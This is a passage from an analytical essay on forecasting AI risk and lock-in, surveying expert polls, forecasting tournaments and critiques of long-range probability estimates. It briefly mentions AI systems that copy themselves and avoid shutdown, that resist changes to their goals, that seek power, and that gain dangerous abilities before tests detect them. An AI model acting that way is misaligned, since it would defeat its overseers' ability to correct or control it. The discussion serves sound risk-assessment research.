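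That is strange if both sides were weighing evidence as probability theory recommends. A superforecaster who learns that well-informed people put the risk eight times higher should usually raise their own estimate, even without understanding why, and a specialist should likewise lower theirs. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely on questions where they could never be shown to be wrong. The participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts, but not short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

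The first of these findings has an innocent explanation too. People who think the danger will come from much more capable AI should make extreme forecasts only for the period when they expect such AI to exist. It is harder to explain why they misjudged other people's forecasts, since they stood to gain by predicting them accurately. Many participants had probably also heard the main arguments before 2022, so the arguments gave them little new information.

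Neither group is neutral. People who think AI could kill everyone are more likely to make a career of studying that risk, so the specialists' concern may be a cause of their expertise as much as a result of it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions where "nothing dramatic will happen" is usually the right answer, and the habit of expecting little change would badly mislead them if AI does change the world.

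### The adversarial collaboration

The institute next tried a smaller group and longer discussions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Josh Rosenberg and colleagues (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), describes an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The participants were 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned people, mostly specialists in AI risk. The project took about two months in 2023.

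The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two groups' odds changed by similar proportions, falling by a quarter for the concerned group and rising by a fifth for the sceptics, although the concerned group's median moved much further in percentage points. The concerned group's odds were 333 times the sceptics' at the start and about 208 times at the end.

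For comparison, the finding that newer AI models resist pressure to change their goals might have a likelihood ratio of 1.4. About 17 independent results of that strength would raise a sceptic's probability estimate from 0.1% to 25%.

The two groups disagreed mostly about the more distant future. They had broadly similar expectations for the next several years, and both thought there was around a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important areas by 2100. They looked for short-run questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even answering that question would have closed only a small part of the gap between the groups.

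The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that people would respond to danger in time. They were much less optimistic about the very long run, giving a median chance of about 30% that AI would lead to very bad outcomes within the next 1,000 years, compared with about 40% in the concerned group. These outcomes included severe losses of population or well-being as well as extinction, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for 2100. Still, they suggest that much of the dispute was about timing.

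This project's definition of existential catastrophe is unusually relevant to lock-in because, besides extinction, it included a collapse in which world output stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population stayed below one million, for at least a million years. Participants who gave any weight to such a collapse were therefore claiming that it could persist on the timescale discussed in *AGI and Lock-in*. Most were probably thinking mainly of extinction, which is obviously permanent.

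### Whether near-term accuracy helps

By 2025, many of the persuasion tournament's short-range questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that specialists and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, and that a person's accuracy had no clear relationship with their estimate of long-run risk. If the more accurate forecasters had been more worried than the others, or less worried, that would have been a reason to favour their view of the long run.

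Both groups underestimated the pace of AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their median date for an AI system to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035, while the specialists' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is modest evidence for trusting the specialists on capability. However, there were few AI questions, and the same surprise, the sudden improvement of language models, affected most of them. The result is also weak evidence about whom to trust on risk, because someone who correctly predicts fast progress can still be wrong that AI will be dangerous.

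Using a different survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly found that people who expected AGI by 2030 or earlier forecast the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are less surprising than they seem. Suppose one person expects AI progress to continue at its present rate until 2040 and another expects it to stall in 2030. They will make nearly identical forecasts for next year, so scoring those forecasts won't show who is right about 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that even people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often disagree strongly about timelines and risk.

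### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now also surveys a standing panel every month, so it can track how opinions change and score more forecasts as they come due. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) compares the answers of computer scientists, economists and other experts with the public's. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts on 71% of forecasts. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. The median expert expected much less progress than the heads of leading AI companies did.

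The institute initially misreported one of the panel's best-known results. It described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and said that the average expert gave the "rapid" one a 23% chance, but the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario was the closest match to reality. The institute corrected the report and its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*, after the blogger titotal and others criticised the wording.

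The average answer would be 23% if every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, even though none of them thought most of the panel might choose it. It would also be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose it and a 77% chance that nobody would. The published figure is therefore consistent with both a confident forecast of mixed opinions and real uncertainty about how fast AI will progress. The closest of the three scenarios could also be a poor description of what happened.

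### Questions close to lock-in

The question in the AI Impacts surveys that comes closest to lock-in is about the chance of extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10%. Disempowerment of this kind seems very like lock-in because it is permanent, but nobody can tell from the answers how much of the 10% is for disempowerment and how much is for extinction. The question also doesn't define how long "permanent" is, and people could reasonably disagree about whether a worldwide human dictatorship would count as disempowering the human species.

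In 2023, 73% of respondents said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and the 2024 figure was similar. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, found that 23.5% named centralisation of power among their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030, more than named any other risk except weapons and cyberattacks. Concentration of power was also one of the most common concerns in the 25 interviews with leading researchers.

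Many experts worry about power in the hands of a few, which is relevant to dominance and motive. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that a scenario can deserve concern because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, so these answers are not probabilities. Questions about a five-year or even a thirty-year period also don't address whether concentrated power would last.

The survey also asked about the speed of change, which matters for dominance because rivals would have more time to catch up if change were slow. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within thirty years. Respondents also estimated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median estimate was below 50% for only one trait,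 taking actions to gain power.

### Opinion, disagreement and truth

The AI Impacts surveys are reasonably good evidence of what AI researchers think, since thousands have responded and checks for bias have found no serious problem. The responses show that serious concern about extinction extends beyond a few activists, but that the field as a whole does not expect it.

Medians are a poor guide to disagreement, however. Two surveys could both have a median of 10% if everyone answered 10% in one, while half the respondents answered 1% and half answered 19% in the other. The tournament and the adversarial collaboration are more informative because they tested some explanations for the disagreement. Unfamiliar arguments and different expectations for the next few years explain surprisingly little of it.

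The truth of a forecast is another matter. Averaging many noisy guesses can give an accurate answer, but only if people make different mistakes. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ experts provide as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,580 respondents in 2024 were worth about 10 independent experts, and so were the 2,778 in 2023. Nobody has measured the actual correlation, but AI researchers see much the same papers, models and arguments.

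Language models are an extreme example of respondents who agree but aren't independent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question about extinction. The median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among researchers. The models learned from overlapping collections of text, which may well include reports of the surveys themselves, so their answers shouldn't be treated as 241 separate confirmations.

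Changes between surveys also hint at how accurate the forecasts are. The predicted date for all tasks moved earlier in each of the last three surveys, by 19 years in total. Forecasters who use all the available evidence should be roughly as likely to move a date later as earlier, so a run of moves to earlier dates suggests that the previous forecasts were too late. Three revisions are too few to be sure, though, and most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. Predictions for many narrower tasks moved the other way, with 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey given later dates in 2023.

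The best argument for asking experts is that the alternatives are often worse. People who make decisions about AI have to assume something about the future, and without surveys they would probably listen to whoever is most famous or most alarming. Grace and colleagues argue that AI researchers are among those best placed to make educated guesses, but say the forecasts are not a reliable guide to the truth. Asking for numbers also exposes inconsistencies, such as the 69-year gap, that vaguer statements would have hidden.

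This case is strongest for questions that will soon have answers. Tetlock's specialists on nuclear proliferation showed that expertise can help even with forecasts 25 years ahead, but the researchers had to wait until 2022 to find out. A monthly panel could show within several years which experts forecast AI capability well, but it would take far longer to show which of them understand dominance or persistence.

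## Whether the assumptions can be better supported

Some critics think no amount of research could support claims about the distant future of AI. Others have proposed ways to improve long-range forecasts, and researchers have tested a few.

### Predicting what nobody knows yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future course of history, because it depends on the growth of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. If someone could work out today exactly what scientists will discover in 2060, those discoveries would be made today instead.

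AGI and any method of giving it stable goals probably depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

People can often predict that a discovery will come without knowing what it will be. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 for the first edition of their AI textbook, published in 1995. By extending the line, they correctly predicted, without needing to know how the program would work, that one would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

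Popper answered examples like this by arguing that trends are not laws. A trend can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change, so he thought it could never support an unconditional prediction. The strength of this objection depends on how far ahead a forecast looks, more than he allowed. The chess forecast looked only two years ahead, which left little time for conditions to change. Farmer and Lafond's data on technology costs suggest that trends remain useful for some years, with errors that grow steadily. Over a century or more, Popper's objection is much stronger.

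Karl Popper had no objection to predictions that one thing will happen if another does, and he thought most predictions in natural science were conditional in this way. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent", which modern society is not. Claims that AGI would make lock-in feasible are also conditional.

A locked-in society might also meet Popper's conditions for long-range prediction. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that has no rivals, resets its AI systems and, in the extreme, halts science. Once science stopped, its knowledge would no longer grow, so Popper's argument from the growth of knowledge would hardly apply to it. The argument is a much bigger problem for predictions of how the world would get to that point. It is also a reason to doubt that such an institution is feasible, since there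 could be obstacles that science has yet to discover.

Critics question Popper's wider case as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Hudelson, who argued in 1980 that Popper had not shown that there are no laws of social development, or that we could not know them if there were. This criticism is fair, but gives forecasters little help until someone finds such a law.

### Probabilities without a basis

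More recently, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three known ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. An inductive estimate comes from past cases, as when an insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers. A deductive estimate follows from a reliable model of how something works. A subjective estimate is the forecaster's own judgement, perhaps backed by a good track record. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these justifies estimates of existential risk from AI.

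Narayanan and Kapoor contrast the risk from AI with the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help scientists calculate how large an impact would darken the sky long enough to make farming collapse worldwide. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that cause mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is informative about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

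Their critique is about extinction, but it also applies to some claims about lock-in. It is weakest against the physical part of the case for persistence, which is quite similar to the asteroid calculation. Engineers know how often bits flip, and from that they can calculate how long a computer could preserve a file. Claims about the persistence of governments at least have a reference class, although people disagree about whether it is the right one. The critique is strongest against claims about dominance, because nobody has a reliable model of how an actor would use AGI to take control, or any past case to learn from.

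Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good track record would not help. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G reports it too unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, greatly exaggerating very small risks. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F would need to answer on the order of a hundred million questions to have a 95% chance of beating G on the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts. On the Brier score, another common measure, F would need about a trillion.

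These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions, so one of them may get luckier questions. If both answered the same ones, about 100,000 would be enough under the same assumptions. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. An ordinary track record is nearly useless for judging someone's estimates of very small risks, but a test designed for the purpose could be practical. It still wouldn't show whether someone who is good at estimating the risk of dam failures, for example, is also good at estimating risks from AI.

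They suspect that scoring rules also push estimates upwards. Under the logarithmic score, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of their range. This distorts estimates less than it seems to. If a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01%, the probability of the event, given what they know, is about 5%, which is half the higher figure and 500 times the lower.

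In one reply, *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus argues that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, but in words that others interpret in very different ways. The reply cites a study in which 23 NATO officers gave widely varying probabilities for the same everyday phrases. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would likely increase existential risk. A commenter on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

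The critique is a good reason not to treat an estimate of 10% as a measurement. It does not support a lower number, because an estimate of 0.1% has the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of AI milestones, where a forecaster can build a relevant record.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

Forecasts about AI can also affect what happens, an effect called reflexivity. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up AI development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. Their main example is Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. It began as Gordon Moore's observation, but the semiconductor industry adopted it as a shared plan. Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up with it.

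Moore's Law was a very successful forecast, and Sarma and colleagues argue that a forecast people use to coordinate can be valuable. But if companies hit a target partly because everyone expected them to, their success does not show that similar forecasts would be right without the same effort.

A warning can prompt precautions that make it inaccurate. Suppose the risk of an AI-enabled takeover would be 30% if nobody published a forecast, and that for every ten percentage points in the published forecast, people take precautions that lower the risk by five points. A forecast of 30% would then lower the risk to 15% and turn out wrong, while a forecast of 20% would lower it to 20% and turn out right. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that election forecasters could in principle allow for the effect of their own forecasts in this way, but they would have to know how people will react, and nobody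 knows that in the case of AGI.

A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raises a related problem. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids without counting human efforts to deflect them, so everyone knows what the estimate means. AI risk has no equivalent baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development. Two people could therefore give different probabilities of catastrophe just because they assume different amounts of safety work.

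Reflexivity matters most for the premises about motive and dominance, and doesn't affect physical ones such as how often cosmic rays flip bits. If rulers come to believe that AGI would let them stay in power forever, more of them may try to use it that way, and their opponents may work harder to stop them.

### Stating claims so that they can fail

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people with experience in forecasting, economics and related fields what research on forecasting AI should prioritise. Of the 32 they invited, 15 suggested questions and 12 then scored them from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. One question, how effective long-term forecasting of AI progress can be, averaged 4.10 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest feasibility score of any question. Only nine people scored it, so the exact averages are unreliable, but the gap is large.

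The experts gave their highest importance score, 4.62, to the question of how to validate forecasts of AI progress. They gave it 3.84 for feasibility, well above average. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe it as the most feasible question, but their table lists several with higher feasibility scores.

Forecasters can check a claim only if it is precise, but a definition precise enough to check may miss what matters for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a Metaculus question on whether machines will reach parity with human intelligence before 2040, to which more than 1,300 forecasters gave a combined probability of 96%. The small print defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% on that definition, but think the definition is so weak that the answer hardly matters for policy.

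Claims about lock-in have the same problem. "AI could make a regime permanent" is too vague to score, and no one alive now could score "a regime will last a million years". A forecaster could instead predict that by 2040 some government will have a police force made up mostly of AI systems whose goals no single official can change. People could check that prediction, but they would learn little about permanence, because such a government might fall a year later.

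Splitting a claim into parts helps with this, because some parts may be checkable even if the whole is not. The experts in the 2020 study gave above-average ratings for importance and feasibility to the question of how to split abstract AI technologies into targets that are easier to forecast. Splitting doesn't necessarily make the final number more accurate, though, because small errors in the same direction compound. If someone gives each of the five premises an 80% chance when 90% would be right, they will put the whole argument at 33% when it should be 59%. The main benefit is that two people who disagree about lock-in can find out which premise they disagree about.

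### Conditional trees and the value of an indicator

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional trees, which are sets of linked questions about earlier events whose answers would change someone's estimate of a later one. Researchers interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters and drew up 75 questions whose answers would affect the interviewees' views on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A small group of superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own forecasts. On average, the questions from the interviews that would have answers by 2030 were about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

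This is decent evidence that careful interviews produce better questions. But the superforecasters were estimating how much they would change their minds, and nobody yet knows whether those changes would make their forecasts more accurate. The starting amount of information was also very small, so nine times as much may still be small.

A simple calculation shows how little a single indicator usually achieves. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 10%, and there is a 30% chance that a particular warning sign will appear by 2030. If it appears, they will raise their estimate to 20%. The average of their possible later estimates has to equal their present one, since otherwise they should change it now. So if the sign does not appear, their estimate $b$ must satisfy

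$$0.3\times 0.20+0.7\times b=0.10,$$

which makes $b$ about 5.7%.

One measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no claim with probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, the squared error that a well-calibrated forecaster should expect. At 10%, it is 0.0900. After the indicator, it will be 0.1600 if the sign appears and about 0.0539 if it doesn't, so the expected value is

$$0.3\times 0.1600+0.7\times 0.0539\approx 0.0857.$$

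The indicator is fairly good. It is 2.25 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, and its appearance would double the estimated probability of the claim. Even so, it reduces expected uncertainty by less than 5%. Ten such indicators would reduce uncertainty by about half if they were independent of one another both when the claim is true and when it is false. Real indicators of AI progress are seldom independent, because one technical advance can set off several at once.

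The rule about averages also helps find mistakes. *a case for nuanced risk assessment* describes someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million and sees a 1% chance of a huge AI-enabled cyberattack. If the attack happened, this person would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000 to the present estimate, which is ten times the estimate they gave. To be consistent, they could move to one in 10,000 at most after the attack. The reply is right that asking people how they would react to future events reveals more than asking for a single number, and their answers can also show that their estimates are inconsistent.

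Warning signs may also fail to appear in time. Barnett and Thiergart describe how AI companies test for "precursor" abilities, which the companies expect models to develop before dangerous ones. A model might gain both at once, for example because a single training method produces both, or it might develop the dangerous ability between two rounds of tests. The absence of a warning sign is therefore reassuring only to the extent that there is good reason to expect the sign to come first.

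### Scoring forecasts before anyone knows the answer

Forecasters have little reason to try hard on questions that won't be scored until after they die. Reciprocal scoring, which the persuasion tournament used for its long-range questions, rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The best way to predict those answers is to work out the true one, provided that thinking harder brings everyone closer to the truth and nobody knows a better way to guess what the others will say.

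Narayanan and Kapoor accept that reciprocal scoring has produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring in some real settings, and mention work on the effects of Covid-19 policies. They doubt that it would work as well for existential risk from AI, where evidence is so scarce that extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth.

The incentives also allow people to agree on a wrong answer. Suppose two forecasters each lose money in proportion to the squared difference between their answers. Neither loses anything if both say 0.03%, both say 3%, or both say 30%. They could match by each trying to estimate the truth, but also by each repeating a number they have both read. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the tournament's medians are now public, so people in a future tournament could start from those and make only small adjustments. Their answers would then be closer together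 without anyone having learned anything new about AI.

Organisers could reduce this problem by asking new questions that have no published answer. They could also mix in questions that will have answers within a few years and keep secret which ones they will score in the ordinary way. That might encourage effort, but forecasters can usually tell from a question's date, such as 2030 or 2100, whether it could be scored that way.

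### Checklists for generalists

Tetlock and colleagues suggest testing another method, a short checklist for generalists, in a follow-up tournament from 2024 to 2049. In their earlier study, specialists on nuclear proliferation were much better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Acting whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation, with false alarms in only 4% of the other cases. The tournament would test whether the checklist could make generalists nearly as good as the specialists.

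The checklist would cover each suspected state's means and motives for building a bomb. Checklists have worked well in surgery and aviation. Tetlock and colleagues expect them to help much less with border changes, whose causes are less regular than those of proliferation. If generalists with a checklist did better on proliferation but not on borders, that would also be good evidence for Treisman's explanation of when expertise helps. So far, that explanation has been tested only on results that were already known.

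The tournament would need questions of moderate difficulty. Everyone can predict that Norway will not build nuclear weapons, and expertise would help very little if every case were as uncertain as Iran's. The tournament is still only a proposal. Its five-year questions could be scored around 2029 and its longest ones in 2049.

Someone could write a similar checklist for an AI-enabled takeover. It might cover who controls enough chips, whether AI systems can replace soldiers and officials, and whether anyone could switch those systems off. The checklist would make forecasts easier to compare, but whoever wrote it would be guessing at the necessary steps, whereas people writing a proliferation checklist can study countries that have built a bomb.

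### AI forecasters

AI systems may soon forecast better than people. ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, tests language models and people on questions about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot be in the models' training data. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

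In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, after adjusting for question difficulty. Extending the trend, it estimated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In Metaculus's summer 2025 tournament, a system built by the British start-up Mantic came eighth out of more than 500 entrants. Models have improved a great deal since then, so these results probably understate what the newest ones can do.

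Those scores come from questions that resolve within weeks or months. The persuasion tournament found that people who forecast the near future well are not noticeably better guides to long-run risk from AI, and there is no obvious reason AI systems would be different. Some people may also be reluctant to rely on AI systems to forecast whether AI systems will be dangerous.

Models may be more immediately useful for checking human reasoning. A model can answer thousands of conditional questions in an afternoon, and researchers can use it to look for contradictions like the one in the cyberattack example. Another such contradiction is that AI researchers give a later date for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks.

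AI might also help supply the missing record of long-range forecasts. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1950, ask it for probabilities about the next 75 years, and score them immediately. They would have to keep all later text out of the training data and choose questions without using their knowledge of what turned out to matter, perhaps by taking them from old newspapers. The forecasts would all cover the same stretch of history, so one unexpected war could make many of them wrong. But this would at least produce thousands of clear forecasts with stated probabilities, which Muehlhauser could not find when he reviewed the past record.

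### Checking the forecasters' work

The 2026 RAND review by Sarma and colleagues focuses on how AGI forecasters could improve. The researchers disclose that they directed the work, checked facts and made revisions, but that three language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) did the primary drafting. That is a good reason to check the review's claims at their sources.

One of those claims is wrong. The review gives the correct dates from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but it explains the later date for full automation of labour by stating that this requires economic deployment as well as capability. In fact, the survey told respondents to ignore adoption. The mistake matters because it makes a puzzling inconsistency in the experts' answers look like a sensible distinction. (People make mistakes like this too.)

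In their review, Sarma and colleagues mainly recommend independent validation. They say that one team or person usually produces each influential model of AI progress, and that outside researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, find errors in the code or test other assumptions. Such checks seem worthwhile, since one blogger's criticism led the *AI 2027* forecasters to revise their model. Outsiders can do them without waiting for AGI. A model that passes could still be wrong about the future, but its conclusions would follow from its assumptions.

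Sarma and colleagues also want the people who measure AI to be independent of the companies that build it. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote them learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public ranking, and it differed substantially from the version Meta released. Such episodes weaken the evidence for capability even when the scores are real.

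They rate some signals as far more robust than others, where "robust" means consistent and independent rather than accurate. They give high ratings to trends in computing and investment and to the general shift towards earlier forecasts, and a low rating to specific dates for AGI.

The review recommends forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, but only in passing. It also suggests that people should reconsider forecasts of slow progress if AI completes several-week software projects on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either event would be much stronger evidence about capability than about the other four premises. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives in the late 2020s, many of the improvements they recommend will come too late to be useful.

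### Evidence, calibration and agreement

Suppose three people put the chance of lock-in at 1%, 10% and 50%. After a long discussion, they might reach agreement by all moving to 10%, simply because it is a natural compromise. They might instead become better calibrated by realising that they know much less than they thought and no longer giving extreme probabilities to things they cannot judge, but they would still know no more about lock-in than before. Better evidence would be an observation or argument with a likelihood ratio well above or below 1, and it might well leave them further apart if they disagreed about what it meant.

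Better evidence is easiest to get about AI capabilities. Sarma and colleagues think the most informative results will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more. Almost everyone expects the models from these runs to do better on benchmarks, so the important question is whether they also improve on tasks unlike anything in their training. Researchers should be able to find out within a few years.

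Experiments that repeatedly retrain a model could provide much better evidence about whether goals are stable than existing tests, which use fixed weights. They could show whether goals survive years of learning, but not whether they would survive a discovery made in the year 5000. Good behaviour in a test would still be limited evidence about new situations, as Barnett and Thiergart warn.

Some aspects of dominance can be measured, such as who owns the most chips and how far ahead the leading company is. Better data on whether AI speeds up AI research would help too, but companies keep most of it private. Who would win a struggle for control depends on so many accidents that research will probably do more to improve forecasters' calibration than to strengthen the evidence. Conditional forecasts may be the most useful. For example, forecasters could estimate how likely one country would be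 to gain lasting control with a six-month lead, and then with a three-year lead.

The assumption about motive may be the easiest to agree on. Hardly anyone doubts that some rulers would like to stay in power indefinitely, and the history of dictatorship is good evidence for it. It is much harder to say whether the people who control AGI would want that, since nobody knows who they will be. Their stated intentions would be weak evidence, because anyone planning to seize permanent power has a good reason to deny it.

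No observation will come in time to test claims about persistence over a million years, and nobody can check whether the estimates are well calibrated. The theoretical case could still become stronger or weaker if more people looked for objections to it. Someone could pay physicists, computer scientists and historians to spend several years looking for a source of drift that no institution could prevent. Suppose they had an 80% chance of finding a convincing objection if stability is impossible, and a 10% chance of wrongly believing they had found one if it is feasible. If they found nothing, the likelihood ratio would be 4.5 in favor of feasibility, which would raise a 50% probability that stability is feasible to about 82%. If they found an objection, that probability would instead fall from 50% to about 11%.

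## Telling evidential questions from value judgements

Researchers could agree about the chance of lock-in and still disagree about what to do. One might see a permanent regime as the worst outcome, another might want a good constitution to be permanent, and a third might care mainly about people alive now. No experiment or forecast could settle those differences in values. Most disputes about lock-in mix them with disagreements about facts, so people can easily end up arguing about facts when they disagree about values, or the reverse.

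### Taking a claim apart

The claim that "preventing AI lock-in should come first" depends on several separate judgements. Some are estimates of how likely lock-in is if nobody acts, how much a particular policy would reduce that chance, and what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Others are about definitions, such as whether a constitution that is very hard to amend counts as lock-in, or whether "first" means before everything else or only before other problems with AI. The rest are value judgements about how bad the locked-in futures would be, how much people in the distant future matter, and what burdens it is fair to impose on people today.

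One way to tell an evidential question from a value judgement is to ask whether more data would change the answer, even if nobody could collect that data in time. Whether a regime will last a million years is an evidential question because a complete record of that period would answer it. The same record would not show whether a safe but unfree society is better than a free one that might destroy itself, so that question calls for a value judgement.

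Another test is to ask whether people with the same values would still disagree. Two committed democrats may disagree about whether AI police would keep a dictator in power. Both would hate that result equally, so they must differ about the facts or about what the words mean. Replacing the disputed word with a description usually shows which. If one counts a durable democratic constitution as lock-in and the other doesn't, they may give very different probabilities for "lock-in" while expecting the same future.

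Neither test is perfect. New facts can change a person's values as well as their expectations. For example, someone who learns what life under constant surveillance is like may come to object to it more strongly. The second test is mostly a thought experiment, because people rarely have exactly the same values.

Still, Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theoretical models or values. In their example, a government official and a venture capitalist accept identical forecasts of AI but reach different conclusions because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

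### Likely and bad

Whether lock-in is likely is a separate question from whether it is bad. A permanent guarantee of free elections would count as lock-in, as would a permanent dictatorship. Tarsney mentions constitutional protection of rights, more democratic government and an independent judiciary as improvements that people might try to make last. Evidence that AI systems can keep fixed goals is encouraging for people with that aim.

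A person's opinion of a regime should not affect their estimate of how long it would last, though the facts behind that opinion may. For example, a kind ruler might face fewer rebellions than a cruel one. But someone who raises their estimate of the probability of lock-in because the prospect frightens them has confused how bad it would be with how likely it is.

People who want to preserve the same institutions can also disagree about making them permanent. If the United States had made its original constitution impossible to amend, it would have kept the clauses that protected slavery. Whether a permanent guarantee of rights is worth the risk of making today's moral mistakes permanent is partly a value judgement, so estimating the chance of lock-in can't settle it.

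### How likely is likely enough?

A simple calculation shows how probabilities and values combine in a decision. Suppose an action costs $C$ and would certainly prevent lock-in, which would otherwise happen with probability $p$ and cause a loss of $L$. On average the action prevents a loss of $pL$, so it is worth taking if

$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

Suppose two people agree on all the facts, including that the probability is 5%, but weigh the loss differently. One thinks it would be 50 times as large as the cost of acting, so their threshold for acting is 2% and they act. The other thinks it would be 10 times as large, so their threshold is 10% and they don't act. A better forecast that confirmed the 5% would not resolve their disagreement.

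| Probability of lock-in | Loss is 10 times the cost | Loss is 50 times the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Do not act | Do not act |
| 5% | Do not act | Act |
| 20% | Act | Act |

Suppose instead that both people think the loss would be 50 times the cost, but one puts the probability at 5% and the other at 1%. They again make different choices, but this time evidence could resolve their disagreement. At a probability of 1% or 20%, the difference in values between the two columns doesn't change the choice.

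The same calculation shows when a dispute about probabilities matters. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the sceptics finished with a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group with 20%. If an action would remove the whole risk, the concerned group should take it whenever the loss is more than 5 times the cost, and the sceptics whenever it is more than about 830 times. If the loss is 100 times the cost, only the concerned group should act, so the dispute matters. If it is 10,000 times the cost, both groups should act, and they don't need to resolve the dispute first.

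Real actions seldom remove the whole risk. If an action would prevent only a tenth of the expected loss, the probability threshold for acting becomes ten times higher. The person who put the loss at 50 times the cost would then need a probability of 20%, and would no longer act at 5%. How well an action works is an evidential question, and forecasts often leave it out. Sarma and colleagues point out that a 20% forecast is little help in judging whether a particular action would change the probability.

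Passing the threshold also doesn't make lock-in the top priority, because preventing a pandemic might pass it by more. And using the formula means assuming that people should maximise the average result. Someone who gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes could accept both the probability and the size of the loss but use a lower threshold.

### Discounting the future

Some numbers can represent either a factual claim or a value judgement. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of going extinct each year, the chance that anyone will be alive in 1,000 years is $0.999^{1000}$, or 37%. A benefit in year 1,000 is then worth, on average, 37% as much as the same benefit today, because there may be nobody left to receive it. Someone who sees no risk of extinction, but cares 0.1% less about each year than the one before, will also value that benefit 37% as much as the same benefit today.

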